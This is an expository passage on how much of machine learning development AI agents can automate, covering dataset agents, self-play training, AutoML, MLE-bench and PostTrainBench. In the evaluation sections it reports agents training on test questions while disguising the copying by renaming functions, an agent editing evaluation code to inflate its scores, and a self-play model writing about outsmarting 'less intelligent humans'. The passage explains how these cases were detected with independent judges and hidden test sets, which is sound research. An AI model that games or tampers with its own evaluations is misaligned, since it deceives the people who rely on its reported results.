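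A profile is safer because nobody has to agree on weights or distances. Anyone who needs a ranking for a particular purpose can still calculate one and state the weights. For most purposes, it would help more if each entry also recorded whether the step requires a person and how many hours people spend on it. Hours can be added together, unlike the ratings.

### What the remaining human steps cost in time

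Time also shows how much an organisation can gain by automating everything except the steps it leaves to people. Let *h* be the share of the original time that the human steps take, and suppose that everything else becomes *k* times faster. If the steps follow one another and the human ones take as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

*S* = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. Suppose building and releasing a new model takes 100 hours, including 20 hours of human steps. If the other 80 hours shrink to 8, the total is 28 hours, and the process is 100/28 ≈ 3.6 times as fast.

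Speeding up the machines further brings smaller and smaller gains. If the rest of the work becomes 100 times faster instead of ten, the total falls only to 20.8 hours, a speed-up of 4.8. Even if that work took no time, the 20 human hours would remain, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*h* = 5. If people instead did their part in 10 hours and the machines were still only ten times faster, the total would be 18 hours and the speed-up about 5.6.

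The human share of the time also grows as the rest gets faster. In the example it rises from 20% to 20/28, or 71%, even though people do no extra work. OpenAI expects the same pattern in its own research, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up more of researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks.

The formula needs elapsed time, not hours of labour. If an administrator approves models only on Monday mornings, an approval that takes five minutes can cause a delay of several days. That step would barely appear in a study of hours worked. Letting a second person approve models could remove most of the delay without changing the number of required human steps.

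AI could also change how long the human steps take, which the example assumes stays the same. It might help people review results faster, but Chan and colleagues note that automated researchers can also produce more experiments and code for people to check in a given time. If the 8 hours of machine work produced twice as much to review, the human steps could grow from 20 hours to 40. The total would then be 48 hours and the speed-up only 2.1, although the company would have more results.

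## Can machines find, collect and prepare their own training data?

For the Twitter age classifier, people chose the data source and did much of the preprocessing by hand. By November 2026, AI agents could do both without anyone approving the results. *Operating an Agent-Driven Dataset Factory* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes Dataset Factory, a system that finds public records on the web and turns them into datasets for machine learning. The system published 14 datasets in 81.5 hours.

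A language model searches the web, reads the field definitions and terms of reuse, and proposes a data source and something to predict from it, such as whether a medical device will face a recall within five years. The model then writes code to build the dataset, and the code runs on a temporary computer. After the model does a further review, ordinary software publishes the dataset on two platforms. The system therefore covers the first three lifecycle steps and also turns a broad goal into a prediction problem.

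People decided which broad fields the system should search, what each dataset had to contain and which checks it had to pass. They also fixed an error in its budget accounts that had stopped construction. But the records contain no human changes to the choice of sources, the labels or the decisions to publish. The process was wasteful, since only 18 of the 54 proposals that got through the search stage became complete datasets, and 14 were published.

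### Choosing the sources

Finding data that will improve a particular model is harder. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, has a huge number of datasets, and their descriptions often leave out important details. In *From Intent to Improvement*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an agent that turns a user's request into a list of requirements, discards datasets that clearly don't meet them, and compares the rest with the request. In a test with 200 requests, it scored 18.9% higher than a commercial AI agent on a standard measure of ranking quality.

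A dataset can match a request and still be little help in training. Chen and colleagues therefore trained three models on the top five datasets from each search system. Training on the datasets their agent chose gave the best accuracy in mathematics, code and medicine.

In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a pretrained model, some benchmarks and a time limit, but no training data. The agents found datasets, decided how to process and combine them, and revised their choices after each training run. One small model reached an average score of 41.1, compared with 15.4 for the best competing method. People chose the benchmarks, wrote the program that ran the training, and supplied instructions on how to look for datasets.

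Agents are less reliable at learning from their own results. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on six benchmarks. In 14 of the 24 combinations, revising the training data raised the agent's score above that of its first valid attempt. But 78% of the runs that continued after reaching their best score ended with a lower one, so an automated process would need to keep its best version rather than its latest.

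Choosing sources also means deciding how much of each to use. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, explain how researchers set the proportions for the language model family Olmo 3. If there are *m* sources, a mixture is a list of shares *p* = (*p*₁, …, *p*ₘ) that add up to 1. The method has three steps:

1. Train many small models, each on a different mixture.
2. Fit a formula that predicts a model's average error from its mixture.
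3. Find the mixture with the lowest predicted error, without repeating scarce data too often.

The method trains 3(*m* + 1) small models for *m* sources, so 24 sources require 75 models. A shortcut recalculates only the shares affected by a change. In a test that ended with 64 sources, it gave results 11.6% better than mixing the sources in proportion to their size. Software set the proportions, but the researchers repeatedly added, removed, split and revised datasets while building the Olmo models, which made the shortcut useful.

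In all these projects, people also set limits on what the software could use. Meng and colleagues specify which public sources agents may use for each benchmark, and forbid training on the test material. *DataChef* (2026) presents a model that writes a whole data-processing pipeline, but people give it the pool of sources. Dataset Factory had the most freedom, because it looked for its own sources and checked their terms of reuse, though it followed a policy that people had written.

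An agent can read a licence, but a person still has to decide whether, for example, a company may train a spam filter on its customers' private mail. An autonomy profile could therefore have two entries for data source selection, one for setting the rules and one for finding sources that meet them. The evidence from 2026 supports a fairly high degree of autonomy for finding sources, at least among public datasets, and a low degree for setting the rules.

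### Collecting and writing examples

Software has long been able to collect data with little human help. A web crawler follows links and downloads pages without a person choosing each one. A mail program can log which messages users move out of the junk folder, although the users are then doing the labelling. Language models can now write training examples themselves. *FABRIC* (2025) credits the Self-Instruct project with pioneering instructions written only by language models.

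Models can easily write training examples, so much of the difficulty is in rejecting bad ones. In *AutoSFT* (2026), an agent reads a model's test results, identifies skills with too few training examples and writes more. If the skill is following an instruction to use no commas, a short program can check each example. A separate review covers the example's meaning, and another check removes examples that overlap with the test questions.

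Training data for agents is more complicated, because each task needs instructions, a working computer environment and a program that checks the result. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, asked five AI agents to write such tasks and judged each one as a data team would before accepting it:

score = gate × difficulty × quality.

The gate is 0 if the task has a serious defect, such as being an old task with new names and numbers, and 1 otherwise. Difficulty is 1 if the model to be trained solves the task in one to four of six attempts, and 0 otherwise. Quality ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well the task brings out the behaviours that the training should address.

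With 45 minutes per task, no agent averaged more than 0.2, mainly because at least three quarters of the tasks they wrote were too easy or too hard. The time limit also contributed to the low scores. When the highest-scoring agent had 180 minutes, its average rose from 0.18 to 0.54, while the cost of a usable task stayed at about $12. These agents could already write usable training tasks, but they also produced many unusable ones.

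### How Absolute Zero invents its own practice

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained on practice tasks that the model wrote for itself. A Python interpreter checks the results, much as the rules of chess determine the winner in self-play.

Each task has a program *p*, an input *i* and an output *o* = *p*(*i*). Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 1, so that an input of 3 gives 7. The model might have to predict the 7, find an input that produces 7, or write the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description. For the first two kinds of task, training repeats the following cycle:

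1. The model sees some of its earlier tasks and writes a new program and input.
2. Python runs the program twice. The task is invalid if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise, the output is stored with the task.
3. The same model attempts the task several times, and *r* is the share of attempts that succeed.
4. The model earns a reward of 1 − *r* for proposing the task, or nothing if all the attempts succeed or all fail.
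5. It earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty for a wrong or badly formatted one.
6. A learning algorithm adjusts the model so that proposals and answers with high rewards become more likely.

A task the model solves in one of eight attempts earns a reward of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, while one it solves in seven earns 0.125. This encourages the model to write tasks near the limit of its ability.

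Zhao and colleagues applied Absolute Zero to a coding model with 7 billion parameters. Its average score on tests of programming and mathematics rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which was trained on 57,000 examples selected by people. But Llama 3.1, a model from a different family, gained less from Absolute Zero (3.2 points) than from a method that used human-selected problems (4.5 points).

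The "zero" refers only to the practice data. People still supplied the pretrained model, Python, the three kinds of task, the prompts, the reward rules and one trivial starting program that returns its own input. During training, the Llama model once wrote about aiming to outsmart "less intelligent humans", and Zhao and colleagues think the method still needs human oversight.

### How long self-practice keeps working

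Later systems have applied similar methods to other tasks, with mixed results. *Dr. Zero* (2026) reports little or no gain after the second round for agents that search for information. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that its model, which answers questions about images, was still improving in the fifth round. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. R-Zero treats the model's own most common answer as correct. Its accuracy peaked in round four and later declined.

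Wang and colleagues suggest that the practice data had stopped containing anything new. To measure this, they train a small model on the data from one round and see how well it predicts the next:

*C*ₜ = *L*(*D*ₜ) − *L*(*D*ₜ₋₁),

where *D*ₜ is the data from round *t* and *L* is the small model's average prediction error after training on *D*ₜ₋₁. If *C*ₜ is close to zero, the new data look much like the old. In the R-Zero run it reached zero in round three, just before accuracy peaked. A high value would not guarantee useful practice, however, since random text is also hard to predict.

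Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) recommend one remedy, bringing in outside material, in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. People can supply this material. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a version of R-Zero in which the model receives a few human-written examples before it generates new questions.

Another remedy is to improve the checking. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to practise tasks with no single correct answer, such as creative writing, which Python cannot mark. One model sets the tasks, a second answers them and a third, the judge, scores the answers. The judge also keeps learning from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. For example, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should be better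 than one written in a single attempt.

This assumption was wrong at first. An outside AI model rated the assembled answer higher in only 21% of comparisons in the first round, rising later to 70 to 80%. The other kind of pair, which ranks the answering model above the task-setting model, was more reliable early on. J-Zero improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero and another rival peaked in the second. When Chu and colleagues kept the judge fixed, improvement levelled off after about three rounds. At least part of the plateau therefore came from the checking, and there may be no fixed limit on how long a model can learn from its own practice.

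### Cleaning, filtering and labelling

Some cleaning tools only suggest repairs, and others carry them out. According to *Data Agents*, RetClean and LakeFill propose values for gaps in a table, while systems such as CleanAgent work directly on the data and adjust their approach after seeing the results.

Code that filters data can run without errors and still change what a dataset means. One Dataset Factory dataset covers US research grants to small firms and is used to predict whether a firm's first grant will lead to a larger one within four years. According to the published description, no outcome affected the choice of records, but the code removes firms if the type of a later grant is unknown. The choice of firms therefore depends partly on information from after the first grant.

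The model that reviewed this dataset approved it after seeing the code but not the full description. A separate review, also by an AI model, found the contradiction, so this case is not evidence that only a person could have caught the mistake. A successful training run is a poor test of the data. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had other agents train models on 12 of the datasets, including this one, and all 12 worked.

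Models can also take over much of the labelling. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), people label between 1% and 30% of a set of mathematics problems and a model labels others. The accuracy of the model's labels rose over three rounds. *RemoteZero* (2026) trains a model without human labels to answer questions about locations in satellite images. Its accuracy rose from 63% to 71% over six rounds and then began to level off, but it kept improving when the researchers added more unlabelled data. The training was short of images and questions, which somebody still had to collect.

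A model can also pick the better of two answers instead of giving the correct one. *FABRIC* cites UltraFeedback, a project that used AI feedback to produce such comparisons on a large scale.

Many of these methods treat an answer as more reliable if the model gives it repeatedly. This works when the model's errors differ between attempts, but a model that misinterprets a problem may make the same mistake every time. The approach is also better suited to mathematics than to matters of preference, such as whether a newsletter is junk.

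### Six levels of data agents

*A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale modelled on the levels of driving automation to rate AI systems that manage, prepare or analyse data.

| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | All the work |
| L1 | Answers questions and suggests code | Use and check the suggestions |
| L2 | Carries out particular procedures with databases and other tools | Design and manage the overall process |
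| L3 | Designs and runs the process for many kinds of task | Supervise |
| L4 | Finds problems worth solving and solves them | Look on |
| L5 | Also invents new methods | Nothing |

The important change comes at L3, when the agent takes over the design of the process. *Data Agents*, a 2026 tutorial based on the survey, lists many L1 and L2 systems for cleaning data, combining datasets and discovering what they contain. It calls the most advanced systems "Proto-L3" because they have some L3 abilities but usually work with a limited set of tools and depend heavily on human-designed safeguards. As with self-driving cars, the top level adds an ability but removes little or no human work.

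Dataset Factory is hard to place on this scale. People designed its sequence of stages, which suggests L2. But it chose its own prediction problems and published the results without anyone approving them, which resembles L4. A separate rating for each kind of decision would describe it better.

*Measuring Data Science Automation* found that tests of AI systems concentrate on well-defined jobs, such as preprocessing data or building a model for a given target. The tests mostly leave out data management and open-ended exploration, including the search for new data sources, so high scores show little about whether an agent could choose its own data.

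### The human work inside the data

People may have done a lot of work on the data behind a system that is described as automatic. Chu and colleagues write that J-Zero needs no external data or human feedback, but its judge starts as a ready-made model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), this series learned from a collection of 40 million pairs of answers. People supervised part of the selection and guided the language models that did the rest. J-Zero therefore depends on many earlier human judgements, although it uses no new ones during its ten rounds.

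Building tests for data agents also takes human work. *AgenticDataBench* (2026), a set of 344 tasks, took more than 1,560 person-hours to build and label, or about 4.5 hours per task. This work is mostly one-off, since other researchers can reuse the tasks. Producing training tasks commercially, however, takes ongoing work. Luo and colleagues report that experts either write the tasks or build and maintain the software that generates them. In both cases, an expert has to define a correct result, and each new field needs its own experts.

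Published costs can make a process look more independent of people than it is. Dataset Factory's run cost about $2.74 per dataset, or $38 for all 14, but this leaves out development and all human labour. At $40 an hour, one hour of human work during the run would have doubled the total. The per-dataset figure still shows what another dataset costs once the system exists and runs without help.

### Did the model learn without people?

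It is disputable whether a system like Absolute Zero learns without people, since its model had already learned from a vast amount of human writing. It can be argued that the later learning was still independent, just as a mathematician who learned from textbooks can discover a theorem alone. Nobody wrote the practice questions or marked the answers, and a million more tasks would have required no more human work than the first thousand. Running each new program in Python also showed the model what the program does, which was information that came from neither its training text nor a person's opinion.

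However, self-practice may mostly develop abilities that came from human writing. Zhao and colleagues' results give this some support. They started with a general model and one with extra training on code, which were the same size and had almost the same average score. The general model gained 7.0 points and the coding model 10.2, so what a model learned before its self-practice affected how much it gained. AlphaZero is a purer case of a machine producing its own training data, because it learned chess without any human games.

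Training on another model's output does not remove this dependence. If a language model labels the messages for a spam filter, nobody has to read them, but the labels still reflect what the language model learned from people. Russell and Norvig judge autonomy by where an agent's knowledge comes from, and by that standard neither the filter nor Absolute Zero's model is fully autonomous. Both can score high if autonomy is judged only by who took part in the later training.

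Absolute Zero's model is most accurately described as having learned without new human examples after pretraining. That is considerable autonomy in learning, but less than "zero data" suggests. For an agent that has to stay useful for years, inherited knowledge may matter less than access to new information. For example, a spam filter could generate practice messages indefinitely without learning what spammers will send next month.

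## Can machines build and evaluate models without people?

By late 2026, software could build a model from an existing training set and evaluate it without people, provided that people had already decided what the model was for and how to score it. Automated model building is much older than language-model agents, and the older methods show most clearly where people make those decisions.

### Model building as a search

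To build a model, somebody has to choose a learning algorithm and its settings, the values that stay fixed during training. AutoML programs such as AUTO-WEKA treat the two choices as one search. They look for the combination with the lowest validation loss, which is the average error on examples that played no part in training:

best (*A*, *s*) = argmin *V*(*A*, *s*),

*V*(*A*, *s*) = (1/*m*) × [*ℓ*(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + *ℓ*(*f*(*x*ₘ), *y*ₘ)].

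Here *A* is an algorithm, *s* is a choice of settings for it, and *f* is the model they produce from the training data. The pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) are the *m* validation examples. The loss *ℓ* measures how bad an answer is, and in the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. "Argmin" means the choice that makes *V* smallest.

Suppose an administrator has 5,000 sorted messages for a spam filter. The software trains each candidate model on 4,000 of them and validates it on the other 1,000. These invented results cover three algorithms with two settings each.

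| Algorithm | Setting | Errors in 1,000 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, which compares word counts | Standard smoothing (default) | 34 | 0.034 |
| Naive Bayes | Light smoothing | 41 | 0.041 |
| Decision tree, which asks a series of questions | At most 5 questions (default) | 62 | 0.062 |
| Decision tree | At most 20 questions | 48 | 0.048 |
| Logistic regression, which gives each word a weight | Strong penalty on large weights (default) | 37 | 0.037 |
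| Logistic regression | Weak penalty on large weights | 29 | 0.029 |

If the administrator compared the algorithms at their default settings, she would pick naive Bayes, which makes at least 34 errors however she adjusts it. The joint search finds logistic regression with a weak penalty, which makes 29.

Trying every combination of ten algorithms, each with five settings and ten possible values per setting, would take 10 × 10⁵ = 1,000,000 training runs. At a minute per run, that is nearly two years. Many AutoML programs therefore use Bayesian optimisation. After each run, the program updates a rough prediction of the loss for combinations it has not tried. It then tries one with a low predicted loss, or one where the prediction is very uncertain.

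The program can only return a combination from the list it started with. It also can't detect that the administrator mistakenly filed half her newsletters as junk, because the formula treats every *y* as correct. She supplied the problem, the data, the loss and the time limit, and the software chose the combination without further help from her.

### Agents that write the training code

A language-model agent can write new training code, so it is not limited to a fixed list of algorithms. According to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026), the usual design gives a language model tools for inspecting data, editing code, running experiments and reading validation results. The agent alternates between reasoning about what to do next and using a tool to do it.

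*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a condensed log of one such run. The agent, Claude Opus 4.5, had ten hours to improve a small language model, Gemma-3-4B, on HumanEval, which tests how well a model completes Python functions.

1. The agent tested the original model on 20 problems, and it solved none.
2. It searched the web for programming exercises and wrote a training script, with a filter to remove any of HumanEval's own problems.
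3. It began training on 203,178 examples, but the run timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete.
4. It cut the training set to 20,000 examples and tried again. After it had fixed a missing file, the new model solved 28.7% of 150 problems.
5. In a final round it used 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%.

The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent's language model. A conventional AutoML program would typically have recorded the time-out as a failed trial and moved to the next combination. The agent worked out what had gone wrong and changed its plan, the kind of work that used to require a data scientist.

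### Competing with people on Kaggle

MLE-bench has become the standard test of agents that do machine learning engineering. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues based it on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a given dataset. In a recent Kaggle competition, contestants had to predict whether a Reddit comment broke a given rule, including rules absent from the training data.

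For each MLE-bench task, the agent gets a description, the data, a metric and a format for its answers. The benchmark's designers split each competition's training data into a new training set and a private test set. The agent submits predictions for the test set, and grading software compares the agent's score with the original human leaderboard. In a competition with 100 to 249 teams, for example, a gold medal requires a score that would have made the top ten.

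The first reference agent, AIDE running on OpenAI's o1-preview, won a medal in 16.9% of competitions. *ScienceFlow* (2026) lists later systems that did far better, including Iris, which won medals in 64.9%, or about 49 of the 75 competitions. Iris had 12 hours per task, half the usual limit.

Scores are higher still on MLE-bench Lite, which contains only the 22 least complex tasks. The full set has another 38 tasks of medium complexity and 15 of high complexity (*Praxist*, 2026). In June 2026, Famou-Agent 2.0 had a medal rate of 80.3% on the Lite leaderboard, according to *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026). That paper's own system, HASTE, won medals in 17 of the 22 competitions after building up a store of reusable skills over several phases, but in only 9 in a single pass without the store. The lower figure better indicates how HASTE would perform in an unfamiliar competition with no preparation.

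The software around a language model also makes a large difference. *MLExpert* (2026) reports that the small model Nex-N2.5-mini won medals in 47.0% of the Lite tasks when it ran in the researchers' own framework, but in 36.4% in Claude Code. People usually design these frameworks. They don't have to repeat that work for each new competition, but it contributes to the score.

These results are strong evidence that agents can build good models for well-specified problems. They probably overstate the agents' ability a little, because the competitions are old and an agent's language model may have been trained on winning solutions. The medal thresholds also date from the original competitions, when contestants had weaker tools.

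### Training another language model

On Kaggle, people have already collected the data. Rank and colleagues removed that help in PostTrainBench, which tests whether an agent can do post-training, the stage that turns a language model that only continues text into a useful assistant. Each run pairs one of four small base models with one of seven tests in subjects such as mathematics, programming and health advice, for a total of 28 combinations. The agent gets the base model, the test, internet access and ten hours on one powerful graphics processor, but no training data or starter code.

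The table shows average scores from Rank and colleagues and from the paper *TrainExplorer* (November 2026). The official models are the versions that the base models' developers post-trained.

| Model or agent | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Base models, no training | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) | 17.1 |
| Base models, shown worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
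| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | 39.0 |
| Official models | 51.1 |

In March 2026, the best agent scored 23.2, compared with 7.5 for the base models and 51.1 for the official ones, so it had closed 36% of the gap between them. By November, the best agent had closed 72%. Repeated runs of the leading agents in the March study typically varied by about two points, so the rise is much more certain than the order of the top two agents.

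The early gains were easy. Base models often fail because they put the answer in the wrong format, and showing them a few worked examples raises their average to 18.1 without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions, and thought further progress would probably need more advanced methods. The newest agents have now passed that level.

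The comparison with the official models is unfair to both sides. Their developers used thousands of hours of computing and the agents had ten, but the developers were building general-purpose assistants, while each agent only had to improve one ability. TrainExplorer's models scored 92% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 85% for the official models, but only 35% on creative writing, where the official models scored 70%.

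Early agents were free to use any method, but nearly all of them relied on supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers) and spent their effort adjusting the data and settings. To broaden the range of methods, TrainExplorer's developers collected more than 300 research papers for its planning agent to search. Its other agents then change one component of the training process at a time, so they can attribute a change in the score to that component. When both systems used the same language model, TrainExplorer switched strategy in 37.5% of cases and scored 39.0, while Claude Code switched in 9.5% and scored 31.7.

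*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress on PostTrainBench to procedures that people designed for the agents. The paper instead generates many post-training tasks so that a language model can learn how to do post-training itself. If that works, agents will depend less on human-designed procedures.

### What people still supplied

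The table compares an AutoML search with the two benchmarks.

| | AutoML search | MLE-bench | PostTrainBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | People | People | People |
| Data | People | People | Agent |
| Metric | People | People | People |
| Method | Software, from a list | Agent | Agent |
| Computing power | People | People, usually one graphics processor | People, one graphics processor |
| Time limit | People | People, usually 24 hours | People, 10 hours |
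| Final choice of model | Software, by lowest loss | Agent | Agent |

Agents have taken over the method and, in PostTrainBench, the data. The metric has stayed with people throughout. *TrainExplorer* even states its problem in almost the same form as the AutoML formula. Given a base model, a task, a budget and a fixed evaluator *E*, the agents look for the training procedure *s* whose resulting model *θ*ₛ scores highest:

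best *s* = argmax *E*(*θ*ₛ).

The set of possible procedures is vastly larger than AUTO-WEKA's list, but *E* is still something the agents receive.

The time limit matters less than it might seem, because agents often stop early. Opus 4.5's average score levelled off after about five hours. Rank and colleagues tried allowing 20 hours but abandoned the longer runs because agents often stopped well before ten hours. Building a model includes deciding when more work is worthwhile, and the agents of early 2026 were not very good at this.

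### What AI laboratories report

A company's own research includes defining the problem and choosing how to measure success. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated Google's research and development from end to end, though some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. OpenAI's figures from the same year suggest heavier use of agents, but people still often stepped in during the longer tasks.

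Automating many parts of the process may speed up the whole only slightly, because the steps left to people limit the total gain. The reports are also hard to compare because each company decides for itself what counts as acceleration, and that choice can affect which of its safety thresholds it has reached.

*ZGCM-1* describes more clearly what people and agents each contributed, though for a much smaller project. Agents managed the computing cluster, prepared data and ran diagnostic tests, which they could repeat as often as they liked. The researchers set the direction, decided which abilities mattered, and gave the agents tested scripts and notes on earlier debugging. They also did most of the design work, where the autonomy ratings were lowest.

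### Running a test and deciding what counts as good

Evaluating a model involves setting a test and running it, and these two jobs need very different amounts of human involvement. Setting the test means choosing the examples, the metric and the score that would be good enough, while running it means feeding the examples to the model and calculating its score.

The spam filter shows why the second job is harder to automate. Logistic regression made 29 errors and naive Bayes made 34. Suppose that 9 of logistic regression's errors were wanted messages that it sent to the junk folder and the other 20 were spam that it let through, while for naive Bayes the numbers were 4 and 30. If losing a wanted message is *c* times as bad as seeing a piece of spam, the total costs are

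9*c* + 20 for logistic regression and 4*c* + 30 for naive Bayes.

The two costs are equal when *c* = 2, and naive Bayes is better for any higher value. If *c* = 10, for instance, its cost is 70 and the other model's is 110. Software can calculate all of this, but the 1,000 messages contain no information about *c*, which depends on how much the users mind missing a letter from the bank.

The choice of measure can also change how agents rank. *MLE-World* (2026) compares several strategies for choosing machine learning experiments on a set of MLE-bench tasks. Base AIDE won gold in 11.8% of its runs, twice the 5.9% for Fusion. But Fusion produced a valid submission 96.1% of the time, against 78.4% for Base AIDE, and its average position on the human leaderboards was 10.4 percentile points higher. The better choice therefore depends on whether someone needs an occasional excellent model or a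 usable one every time. *MLE-World* bases its conclusions on average position, partly because there were so few golds, six for Base AIDE and three for Fusion in 51 runs each.

PostTrainBench's average also depends on a choice that Rank and colleagues made. They weight each test by

*w* = 1 / (official models' score − base models' score),

and then scale the weights so that they add up to 1. The gap is 85.0 − 1.5 = 83.5 points for function calling and 29.2 − 1.7 = 27.5 points for competition mathematics, so a point gained in mathematics counts about three times as much. This is a sensible way to stop the easiest gains from dominating the average. Equal weights would also have been defensible, and would have favoured agents that are good at function calling.

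Data scientists have long distinguished between the two jobs. In CRISP-DM, a widely used description of data science projects, testing models against each other is part of the modelling stage. "Evaluation" is a later check that the project has met its business objectives and that nobody has overlooked anything important. Of the 15 tests for AI assistants that *Measuring Data Science Automation* tabulates, only two require this later check, and neither measures how well the assistant does it. High scores on those tests are therefore almost no evidence that a machine can set an evaluation.

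A machine could still do much of the work of setting an evaluation. A language model can draft test questions, point out that accuracy is a poor metric for unequal groups, or estimate *c* from how quickly users rescue different kinds of message. In each case it would be trying to find out what people want, and they could tell it that it was wrong. An autonomy profile should therefore list running the evaluation and setting it separately. On the evidence from 2026, autonomy is high for running it and low for setting it, although nobody has tested machines very thoroughly on setting evaluations.

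### When the builder also does the grading

A test score never measures a model's quality perfectly, so it can help to think of it as a sum:

score = quality + measurement error.

Choosing the model with the highest validation score favours good models, but it also favours models whose scores are too high by chance. Among a hundred equally good spam filters, the one with the best score is the one that happened to suit the validation messages. This happens even when nobody cheats, and it gets worse as the software tries more candidates.

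The problem is more serious if the system that builds the model can influence the error. A spam filter that picked its own test messages could get a perfect score by choosing messages it had memorised. An agent under pressure to raise a score can improve the model or make the test easier, and the second may take much less work.

PostTrainBench forbade agents to train on the test questions, and the agents often repeated this rule in their own notes. Rank and colleagues still found violations when they had a separate language model inspect the code from each run. It flagged Claude Opus 4.6, the agent with the highest average score, 12 times across 84 runs. In one case, the agent had put test problems into the training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. A model trained this way can reproduce the answers without having become any better at programming.

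Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding such shortcuts. Their results only partly support this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags. Some violations also look accidental. The function-calling test's questions are online in a folder labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on them, apparently without identifying them as test questions. The inflated score is equally misleading whether or not the violation was deliberate, so a safeguard that only looks for bad intentions would not be enough.

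What counts as cheating is debatable. Opus 4.6 studied which test questions its model had got wrong, then generated training data aimed at those weaknesses. Data scientists routinely target a model's errors this way, and it is good practice when the errors come from validation examples. Rank and colleagues count it as contamination here because the errors came from the test that would decide the final score.

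A much clearer case occurred in an earlier trial of PostTrainBench, which used simpler instructions. An agent running in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, changed the evaluation code to inflate its scores. Rank and colleagues then revised the instructions and added the language model that inspects each run.

### Can a test be trustworthy without a person?

A trustworthy test must be independent of the system that built the model, but software can often provide that independence, so a person does not always have to do the grading. In MLE-bench, the agent never sees the answers for the private test set, so it cannot train on them. *ScienceFlow* describes a similar safeguard inside an agent system called Arbor, which uses results on held-out data to select which of the agent's changes become part of the solution.

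Statistics can even put a limit on how misleading such a test is likely to be. Suppose *k* models are finished before anyone tests them, and the *n* test messages are a random sample of the mail that the filter will face. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that any of the measured error rates is wrong by *ε* or more is at most

2*k* × e^(−2*nε*²).

With 1,000 messages and one model, the chance of being wrong by five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. With 20 models, that limit rises to 27%, but using 2,000 messages lowers it to 0.2%. No person has to inspect the models. But if an agent uses its test score from each attempt to adjust its next model, the formula's conditions aren't met and the agent can be wrong more often than these limits, which is a good reason to keep the final test hidden until the end.

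The guarantee also holds only for mail like the test messages, and only if somebody labelled those messages correctly. If the administrator tests the filter on office mail and then installs it at a school, it no longer applies.

Another AI model can act as an independent judge when there are no fixed answers to compare. The judge in PostTrainBench read far more code than the researchers could have checked by hand, and any run it flagged for violations received only the base model's score. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed some violations and flagged some runs that had none. A judge with the same training as the builder may also miss the same problems, so agreement between them is not always independent confirmation. People could estimate how often the judge is wrong by checking a random sample of its decisions, which takes much less work than checking every run.

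Proof checkers, which verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, offer the strongest assurance. Their result is equally reliable whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. The builder can try as many times as it likes, because a wrong proof will not pass by luck. People still have to check that the theorem expresses what they meant. For example, a proof could establish that a spam filter never deletes a message from anyone in the user's address book, but not that it deletes only junk, because nobody has a formal definition of junk.

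## Can deployed systems monitor and retrain themselves?

Testing a spam filter measures how well it handles mail like the test messages, but real mail keeps changing. Once the filter is in use, a person or a program has to notice when it gets worse and correct it. In narrow settings, software can do all of this alone. For Waymo's driverless taxis, which have unusually detailed public records, engineers and safety committees still did much of this work in 2025 and 2026.

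### The retraining loop

Concept drift in a spam filter can affect either the messages or their correct labels. Spammers who start advertising a new product change *P*(*x*), the mix of messages *x* that the filter receives. Users who lose interest in a newsletter they once wanted change *P*(*y* | *x*), because the same message now deserves a different label *y*. Software can detect the new product from the messages alone, but it needs some sign of what users think to detect their loss of interest.

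Keeping a deployed model accurate means repeating a loop:

1. Detect that the model's performance has dropped or that its inputs have changed.
2. Decide whether the change justifies an update.
3. Gather and label new data.
4. Retrain the model.
5. Test the new model against the old one.
6. Release the new model, often to a few users at first, or go back to the old one if it causes trouble.

When a person's approval is needed, it is usually for the decision to update (step 2) or the release (step 6). Rolling back to an earlier model is a good remedy for a faulty update, but it does not help against concept drift, because the earlier model is even further out of date.

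### A drift detector with numbers

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed a simple way to automate the first step. Their detector counts a model's errors. After *i* messages with an error rate of *p*, the standard deviation of that rate is

*s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*i*).

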